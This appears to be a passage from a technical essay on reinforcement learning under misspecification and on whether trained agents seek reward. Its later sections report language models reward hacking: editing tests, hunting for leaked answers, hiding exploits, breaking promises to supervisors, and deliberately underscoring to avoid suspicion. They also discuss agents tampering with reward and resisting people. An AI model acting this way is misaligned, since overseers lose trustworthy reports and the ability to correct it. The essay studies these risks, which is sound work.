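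If the designer wanted varied answers, the collapse is a reward mismatch, because the collapsed model scores well on the training objective. One remedy is to train with the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_* \,\|\, q)$, where $p_*$ is the filtered model. This heavily penalises a model for assigning very low probability to any correct answer. In the three-token experiment, the best model by this measure kept its variety but was correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's 35%. With a model that limited, the designer has to give up either variety or accuracy.

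## Worlds and rewards outside the learner's hypotheses

The true world or reward may also be missing from the hypotheses a learner considers. Bayesian agents such as AIXI plan with a class of candidate worlds, and other systems infer their objective from a class of candidate rewards.

### Learning which world is real

A Bayesian learner gives each world $\nu$ in its class a prior probability $w(\nu)$. After it has observed a sequence $x$, Bayes' rule gives

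$$w(\nu \mid x) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(x)}{\sum_{\rho} w(\rho)\,\rho(x)}$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability of $x$ in world $\nu$. The learner predicts with the average of all the worlds, weighted by these probabilities. If the true world $\mu$ is in the class, this average gives every sequence at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, which limits how wrong the learner can be.

Suppose the true world is deterministic and has a prior probability of 1/1,000, and the learner always predicts the outcome it considers most likely. Whenever it is wrong, it had given the actual outcome a probability of at most 1/2. Each error therefore at least halves the probability the learner assigns to the whole sequence so far. Since that probability can't fall below 1/1,000, the learner makes at most nine errors, however long it runs.

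David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, in random worlds, the learner's predictions about the entire future converge to the true probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) applies this result to agents to show that, with probability 1, an agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the correct value. The proof does not assume that the world is Markov or stationary, or that the agent can recover from mistakes.

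But the theorem covers only the policy that the agent follows, so the agent can settle on a suboptimal policy even when its class contains the true world. Suppose an agent in state A of the two-state example gives a 55% probability to the true world and 45% to one where going to B means earning 0 forever. It values going to B at $0.55 \times 18 = 9.9$ and staying at 10, so it stays forever, and its estimate of 10 is correct. Leike describes an extreme version, the dogmatic prior, which makes any departure from a chosen policy look disastrous. An agent with this prior keeps to that policy as long as the policy earns some reward.

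### When no hypothesis is right

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens when the truth is missing. Under certain conditions, the learner's belief ends up within a limited set of hypotheses, which may contain more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy, or KL divergence, from the truth. For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ and a hypothesis that says $q$, this is

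$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner allows only 0.3 and 0.8 as the probability of heads and considers them equally likely at first. The relative entropies of the fair coin with respect to these hypotheses are 0.087 and 0.223, so belief should concentrate on 0.3. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.3 against 0.8 by 0.375, and each tail multiplies them by 3.5. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are about 800,000 to 1 in favor of 0.3.

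Someone now offers the learner a bet on every toss that costs 0.4 and pays 1 on heads. The bet is worth 0.1 on average, but the learner values it at $-0.1$ and refuses. Over 1,000 tosses it misses out on about 100 units, and each further toss tends to make it more certain of its valuation.

If the chance of heads were 0.3, 100 tosses would give about 30 heads, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Getting 50 heads is more than four standard deviations above that, which suggests that 0.3 is wrong. Bayes' rule does not detect this because it only compares the hypotheses with each other, and 0.8 fits even worse. A separate test of fit would reveal the problem, but it would not supply the missing hypothesis.

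The learner's beliefs may never settle, as Berk also showed with an example. If the coin is fair and the learner considers only 0.3 and 0.7 as the probability of heads, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Each head moves the odds one step towards 0.7, and each tail moves them one step back. The odds follow a random walk, so the learner is almost certain of 0.3 at some times and of 0.7 at others. It therefore never stops switching between accepting and refusing the bet.

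The agent's actions also complicate learning, because they affect which data it sees. If each of two actions produces data that favour the hypothesis under which the other action is better, the agent will keep switching between them. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study such agents and point out that their actions do not always converge.

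### An agent inside its own world

Adding a heads probability of 0.5 to the class would solve the coin problem, but an agent in the real world has no such simple fix. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that traditional theories treat the agent as separate from its environment and able to model it in every detail. A real agent is part of its environment, so its models have to fit inside the environment they describe. If the state of the world takes $N$ bits to write down and the agent's memory is only some of those bits, the agent cannot store the whole state.

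A very complicated world might still have a short description, since a few laws and a simple starting point can generate it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* measures description length by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. The paper treats the agent as a computation that the environment carries out.

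But a short program for the world is not enough to predict it in time. To predict tomorrow exactly, the agent would generally have to simulate everything that affects tomorrow, including its own simulation, and finish before tomorrow arrives. The hypotheses it can use must therefore leave something out.

AIXI avoids this problem only because it is not computable. Leike notes that its class of computable worlds therefore contains no world with another AIXI in it.

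### Agents that model each other

The same difficulty arises whenever learners share an environment. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the others if its prior gives nonzero probability to the policies they follow, a condition called a grain of truth. But the others may also be Bayesian agents, whose policies depend on their beliefs about the first agent. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about policies in that class.

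Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player assumes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response is then a policy of the same kind, so it belongs to the class of policies the players consider possible. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, it no longer contains the best response.

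Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", even when the program consults the same oracle. A program could try to cause a contradiction by asking which output is more likely and then producing the other. The oracle avoids this by answering at random with equal probability. Each output then has a probability of exactly 1/2, and the rules allow either answer when the probability equals $p$.

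Leike and colleagues use this device to construct a class that contains every computable policy as well as the relevant Bayes-optimal ones. The oracle is not computable. A program can approximate it ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close the approximation is at any given time.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues complete a proof that the earlier paper had only suggested. They show that if Bayesian players share an oracle, know the rules of a repeated game and see each other's moves, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

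Players who do not know the rules of a game can fail to learn to play it well. In matching pennies, one player wins when two coins show the same side, and the other wins when they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The second player wins a third of the rounds but could win all of them by playing the opposite of the pattern. Leike and colleagues show that with dogmatic priors, both players can be Bayes-optimal and still never change their strategies.

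Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent draws one world at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that world for a while, and then draws again. If all players do this in an unknown computable game, the probability that each player is within any fixed distance of its best response approaches 1. But this standard again measures value from the player's current situation, so it ignores losses from traps the player has already entered.

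*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents that also predict their own future actions. These constructions show that agents can hold consistent beliefs about each other, but require far more computation than any real agent has.

### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism from 2020 onwards for agents whose hypothesis class does not contain the true world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. It values a policy by its lowest expected reward under any member, and picks the policy with the highest value.

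Suppose the hypothesis for the coin is the set of all chances of heads between 0.45 and 0.8. In the worst case, the bet is worth $0.45 - 0.4 = 0.05$, so the agent accepts it without knowing the exact chance. A set can also describe part of a world and leave the rest open. For example, "every second digit is 0" may be exactly true of a sequence whose other digits are too complicated to model. If the true world is in the set, the agent can expect at least the worst-case value. Requiring the true world to be in the set is still a form of realizability, but a weaker one.

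Learning requires a new update rule, because an agent that plans for the worst case and then applies Bayes' rule to each distribution may abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Aryal and colleagues, whose agent chose well in Newcomb's problem, give each distribution $\mu$ a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. The value of a reward function $f$ is then

$$\min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)} \left(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\right)$$

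When an observation rules out a possible future, that future's contribution to expected reward moves into the offset. For example, if a distribution gave a 50% chance to a ruled-out future with reward 1, its offset rises by 0.5 (with $\lambda = 1$). So the agent still counts the reward it would have received had things gone differently. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule gives the same results as ordinary Bayesian updating, which the researchers confirmed in four simple tests.

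Their next test had two actions that give a reward of 1 with unknown probabilities, which could change at every step between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first action and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second action, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Bayesian agents that were certain of an unsuitable pair of probabilities chose the first and risked an average of 0.3. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second action, so this test mainly shows the danger of an arbitrary prior.

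In the last test, one action gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other did so with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the action that looked better occasionally carried a penalty of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent did not. The table shows the agents that always chose the action they currently considered best.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
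|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The regret figures imply that each run lasted 100 steps and that each choice of the dangerous action added an average of 9.6 to regret. The infra-Bayesian agent typically chose it once, and the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior chose it about 64 times. Thompson sampling hardly helped, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5% under the same prior.

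This is evidence about bad priors more than about missing hypotheses. The Bayesian agent's hypothesis class included risky worlds, with a prior probability of 1%. A single catastrophe would have convinced the agent that it was in a risky world, but too late to avoid that catastrophe. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

Because of its pessimism, the infra-Bayesian agent kept choosing the worse action when 99% of worlds were safe, and had about 100 times the Bayesian's median regret. The agent's behaviour also depends on the set its designer chooses. If the set for the coin runs from 0.3 to 0.8, the agent refuses the favourable bet, as the misspecified Bayesian did. If the set is too narrow, it may exclude the truth, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

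The program saves computation by storing only the extreme points of each set, but it handles only small problems without states. Aryal and colleagues also note that their regret bounds still grow linearly with time.

### Rewards outside the reward model

When a system learns its reward from people's judgements, its candidate rewards may not include the intended one. Suppose people want short answers to simple questions and long answers to difficult ones, but the reward model takes only an answer's length as input. If 70% of the comparisons concern simple questions and evaluators always choose as intended, they prefer the short answer 70% of the time. The standard preference model from the previous sections then scores short answers higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ (with $\beta = 1$). A policy that maximises this score gives short answers to all questions, including difficult ones.

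As with the coin, fitting the model finds the hypothesis closest to the data in relative entropy, and more comparisons only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. To remove the resulting reward mismatch, the designer would have to include the question in the reward model's input.

The assumed link between people's preferences and their behaviour can also be wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour, usually by assuming that they act nearly optimally. Suppose a person in the two-state example always stays in state A because they discount the future heavily, with a factor of 0.4. An algorithm that assumes a factor of 0.9 will infer that staying in B gives them at most 1.11 per step, when the true figure is 2. A robot that acts on this inference will also stay in A and collect 10, when it could have collected 18 by moving to B. More observations of the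 person staying in A would not correct the error.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate analyse how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes seriously wrong. The later paper examines the discount factor among other assumptions and concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Even a correct model may leave several rewards possible. In the example, the person's choice gives only an upper limit for the reward in B. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this problem together with misspecification.

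The reward signal can be faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. If a sensor always reads 1 in some state, the true reward there might be 1 or 0. The agent can't distinguish the two cases from its observations, so without further assumptions no amount of exploration will reveal the true reward.

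One remedy for faulty reward sensors is to choose at random among states with high readings instead of always seeking the highest. If 100 states qualify and only one has a faulty sensor, the agent ends up there 1% of the time, while an agent that maximises the reading always goes there if the faulty reading is the highest. Another remedy is to get information about a state's reward from elsewhere as well, so that the agent doesn't rely only on that state's sensor.

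### How a small reward change can switch the policy

A small error in the reward can change the optimal policy. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) starts from the standard result that if no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no optimal Q-value changes by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The optimal policy can still change abruptly, because it depends on which action has the largest Q-value, and a small change can alter which action that is when two Q-values are close.

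In the two-state example, going to B is worth 0.8 more than staying in A. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gap guarantees that reward errors below 0.04 cannot change the best action in A, though in this example it takes errors of 0.4 to change it. But when two actions are tied, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make either one the only optimal choice. Xu proves this by raising one action's Q-value slightly and using the Bellman equation to find the reward that produces the new values.

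Ties in reward are common with language models. If a program checks only the final answer, a sound derivation and an invented one that ends in the right number both get a reward of 1. A tiny penalty for length would then favour the shorter one.

But a switch between tied policies does not by itself reduce the intended return much. If the training reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the intended reward everywhere, a policy that is optimal for the training reward falls short of the best intended return by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.2 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. A large loss requires a large error somewhere. In the derivation example, the serious error is that the reward gives no credit for sound reasoning, and the length penalty only determines which of the tied policies the model learns.

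Xu cites several experiments that fit this account. In one, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason by rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of responses that met all the user's other instructions fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. In another, models learned to pass coding tests by tampering with them. Penalising signs of cheating in their written reasoning made them pass honestly more often, but they also learned to cheat without mentioning it.

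Xu tested small changes directly by training a 72-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly modifying the safety reward model led to large changes in scores on a range of safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts. These results show that training is sensitive to small changes, but Xu does not report how much the rewards changed, and noise in training can also make runs differ.

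A bonus for random behaviour makes the optimal policy change smoothly with the reward. If the bonus has strength $\alpha$, a reward change of at most $\varepsilon$ can move at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

of the probability in any state from some actions to others. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 5% when $\alpha$ is 1 but 50% when $\alpha$ is 0.1. A stronger bonus gives more stability, but the policy then more often takes actions it estimates to be worse. The bonus also cannot make the model prefer sound derivations to flawed ones if both still earn the same reward.

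## Whether the theorems show that trained agents seek reward

If a trained agent pursued reward for its own sake, correcting the reward function would not be enough, because the agent might still earn more by taking control of whatever delivers the reward. The convergence theorems can seem to imply that this will happen. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reinforcement learning algorithms converge to a policy that is optimal for the reward they receive.
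2. A long enough training run comes close to that limit.
3. In the real world, an agent could receive more reward by controlling the reward signal than by doing its task.
4. Therefore, a sufficiently trained agent will seize control of the signal if it can.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review the argument that agents such as AIXI would seek power to intervene in their own reward. AIXI maximises expected reward by definition, so the argument does not depend on a convergence theorem. A trained agent is not defined this way, so the first two premises must establish that it maximises expected reward.

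Suppose state A of the two-state example has a third action, "rewire", which gives a reward of 0 and sets the reward signal to 10 at every later step. Rewiring is worth $0.9 \times 100 = 90$, while going to B is worth 18. If a simulator lets the learner try every action in every state infinitely often, Q-learning converges to these values, and the greedy policy rewires. But a learner whose Q-values start at zero and who never tries "rewire" leaves that action's value at 0 and can settle on going to B, which is suboptimal for the reward signal but is what the designer wanted.

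### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that real agents will not try such actions. Turner's example is an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that repeatedly applies the Bellman operator to a complete model would propagate the drug's value back to the agent's current state, and the optimal policy would be to travel there. A real agent instead learns from what it has done. It would soon destroy itself if it tried every action even once, so it will not explore that way, and Turner concludes that the convergence theorems do not apply to it "even in spirit".

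The rest of the objection concerns what reward does during training. A basic policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each action by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the return that followed. The return sets how strongly the update reinforces the action the agent has just taken. An action that never occurs contributes nothing, however large its reward would have been.

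Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press updates the robot, strengthening whatever led it to put the trash there, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. The robot may later work out that the button causes these updates, but it has no trained tendency to press it. It also has a reason not to, since pressing the button could turn it into a robot that no longer collects trash.

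Some people reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, every update that favours reward also favours reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people mostly pursue other things.

Turner does not rule out agents that value reward to some extent, and accepts that AIXI would seize its reward signal. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. Turner also accepts that if a robot hit the button by chance early in training, it would become more likely to hit it again. The essay recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model the consequences.

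This last concession shows that "even in spirit" goes too far. Finite-sample guarantees replace infinite visitation with coverage, so an agent can learn that an action yields high reward without trying everything. If rewiring occurs in a fair share of training episodes, the agent will learn about it as it would about any other action. Whether an agent learns to tamper therefore depends on what its training covers, and Turner is right that the theorems don't apply to forms of tampering that never occur in training.

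### Maximising reward and having reward as a goal

A convergence theorem is about behaviour, specifically which action the policy takes in each state of the MDP, so it does not imply that the agent represents reward as a goal.

The cart from the first section has converged to scanning the same parcel forever. If its engineers switch off learning and then start rewarding deliveries, the cart will keep scanning, because nothing in its table depends on the new reward. An agent with reward as its goal would switch to deliveries once it knew about the change. The two agents could behave identically in training, and no theorem about optimal policies distinguishes them.

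Researchers define reward-seeking differently. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward, whether or not it represents reward internally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin met neither definition, although they had collected nearly all the available reward in training.

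### A learning process outside the environment

The argument also assumes, without stating it, that the agent's actions affect the environment but never the process that trains the agent, as in an MDP. Demski and Garrabrant call agents that are separate from their environment in this way "dualistic". *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the part about rewards the "secure feedback assumption", meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the true one.

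A real learner runs on a computer inside its environment, so its actions might change any part of the Q-learning update: the observed reward, the transitions it learns from, or the step size $\alpha_t$. Each of these changes affects the theorem differently.

If actions can change the reward, the theorem may still hold. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) write the observed reward as $R(s_t; \Theta_t)$ and the intended reward as $R(s_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_t$ is the reward program's settings at step $t$, which the agent's actions can change. In their example, the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. With one diamond and three rocks, the highest possible intended reward is 1 per step. An agent that makes the program count rocks as positive can push everything into the goal area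 and observe a reward of 4 per step, while the intended reward is $-2$.

If the learner observes $\Theta_t$, then $\Theta_t is part of the state and the problem is again a stationary MDP. Q-learning then converges to the optimal policy for the observed reward, which may involve tampering. If $\Theta_t$ is hidden, the learner observes only part of the state, and its limit can depend on how it explores.

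Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" only for inappropriate influence on the reward process, either on its program or on the information the program receives. They exclude gaming, where the agent finds an unintended way to score well under an intact reward function. Tampering also differs from the corrupted reward channels of the previous section, where a sensor could be faulty without the agent causing the fault. A system that changes its users' preferences may be tampering if those users supply its reward.

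Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated world in which agents can physically tamper with their reward readings. The positions of two blocks encode the reward, and the agent can push both. According to *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later one. If a push adds 5 to each reading it corrupts, the temporary change is worth 5 and the permanent one 50 at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that maximizes only the next reward has no reason to prefer the permanent change.

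The assumption that every state-action pair is visited infinitely often can fail if an agent's actions affect its training data. An agent that foresaw how training would change it could avoid certain actions to prevent that change. A 2026 study examined whether language models can resist training by controlling what they explore.

An agent that can change its step size can stop itself from learning. In the earlier run of six updates, the entries for "stay" and "go" in A were 1 and 0 after the fifth update. If an action then set $\alpha_t$ to zero permanently, the greedy policy would stay in A for a return of 10. One more update would have led it to B and a return of 18. Finite-sample bounds fail here too, since they also assume that the algorithm keeps running as written.

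Making the learner part of the state, as with the reward program, would not repair this. The state would have to include the Q-table. If each of the table's four entries can take 1,000 values, there are $10^{12}$ possible tables, and a lookup table with an entry for each would be far larger than the original. That larger table would also be part of the learner, so the state would have to include it too, which would require a still larger table.

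Designers can also have an agent learn its reward function while acting to maximise it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties of such a learning process. The process is unriggable if the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to maximise, and uninfluenceable if it works purely by learning facts about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse holds when the set of possible environments is large enough.

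No standard theorem shows that an agent that can alter its own training will end up maximising reward. But the fact that the theorems don't cover such an agent is not evidence that it won't try to.

### An argument that does not need convergence

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a different argument for expecting reward tampering. They consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations. When it receives a large reward, it can conclude either that its goal is whatever the reward was meant to indicate or that its goal is for the reward to be sent. No observation can refute the second conclusion.

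Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, and from then on the best plan is to control what the camera sees and keep anyone from interfering.

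The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out finding the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the difference costs little.
5. Some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
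6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends on the prior, the reward lost by testing and the planning horizon. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would earn 1, and testing means giving up one step's work. An agent that gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance expects to gain $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ per remaining step, so the test is worthwhile if more than 15 steps remain. At a probability of one in a billion, more than 1.5 billion steps would have to remain.

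Cohen accepts that the assumptions can fail. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about computers on planet Earth, so the program would not test the alternative. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead would give up too much reward by testing. Cohen has also designed an agent that does not plan in the way the second assumption requires.

In the interview, Cohen replies to Turner that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what counts as success in each, so it must treat some observation as evidence about its goal. Cohen calls that observation reward, and the agent can interfere with the physical process that delivers it. Cohen also points out that evolution works slowly and tests policies only in real lives, while a learning algorithm with a model of the world can also test them in imagined situations. Such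 an algorithm could favour tampering that no agent had ever tried, which answers Turner's point about exploration for the methods that the 2023 note leaves out.

The remaining disagreement is about how a trained agent chooses its actions. Cohen's idealised agent chooses them to maximise reward, but Turner's robot could understand its button perfectly, satisfy the assumption about forming hypotheses, and still plan to collect trash. Cohen's reply seems strongest for agents that must discover their tasks by trial and error. An agent that gets its tasks in words has less need of a reward signal to learn what to do, though it might still come to treat signs of a satisfied user as its goal.

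### Evidence from language models

Recent models exploit their graders, which researchers call reward hacking, a term that covers both gaming and tampering. The best-known example is Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Højmark and colleagues cite it as showing that a model rewarded for unintended behaviour can become misaligned on prompts unlike those it was trained on. Developers can partly prevent this by using prompts that narrow the gap between what they intend and what training rewards.

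Hacking can also spread from one task to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned three small models on synthetic examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning in an environment built for studying reward hacking. On HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% to 38%, and it also rose in the other two models. That increase is the combined effect of both training stages.

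In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models hard programming problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for it, first in the project's history, then in the version-control system's storage, and then across the whole file system. Most of these searches were on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. That fits Turner's account, in which reward reinforces whatever worked before, but an agent deliberately seeking reward might also search, since it could not know in advance that the search would fail.

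Højmark and colleagues describe cases involving models from two developers. The independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The Mythos model gave up some of its score even though it was reasoning about its evaluators.

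One can test whether a model acts on beliefs about reward by changing the reward, as the engineers did with the cart, and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs instead. They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents say that the grader prefers one behaviour and the company's leadership prefers the opposite, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. The documents need to cover leadership as well because a model trained only on documents about the grader might infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

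They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
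|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly than the early one in a test about falsifying reports. Averaged across 14 evaluations involving harmless choices of coding style, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew over four checkpoints. The relative influence of users, company leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

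Training that rewards hacking has a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the files containing their tests. For one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points in the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points in the hacking version and 2 in the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

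Models' internal representations also provide evidence. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easier to hack differently from those that are harder to hack. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation. Written reasoning is weaker evidence, since a model can mention a grader without acting on the thought. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) therefore separately scores whether a model's reasoning mentions the grader and whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer.

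These results make it hard to maintain that reinforcement learning never produces models that act on beliefs about reward. But they don't support the argument from convergence, because no language model comes close to trying every sequence of tokens. A model can plausibly stumble on these exploits while sampling, for example by editing a test file, and training can then reinforce them. It is much less likely to stumble on a way to seize control of the computers that run the training. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) found that even models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks rewrote their own reward function in well under 1% of trials.

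The results also do not show that reward is any model's ultimate goal. A model might please its grader to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself, and Højmark and colleagues' measure deliberately counts this as well as seeking reward for its own sake. The broken promises do not meet Turner's definition either, because the late checkpoint broke its promise in order to complete the task, not to collect reward without completing it. The increase during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents could also have changed more than the beliefs they targeted.

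More training on the same tasks may not stop a model from seeking reward if it already does, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will score highly can get as much reward as one that does what its developers intend.
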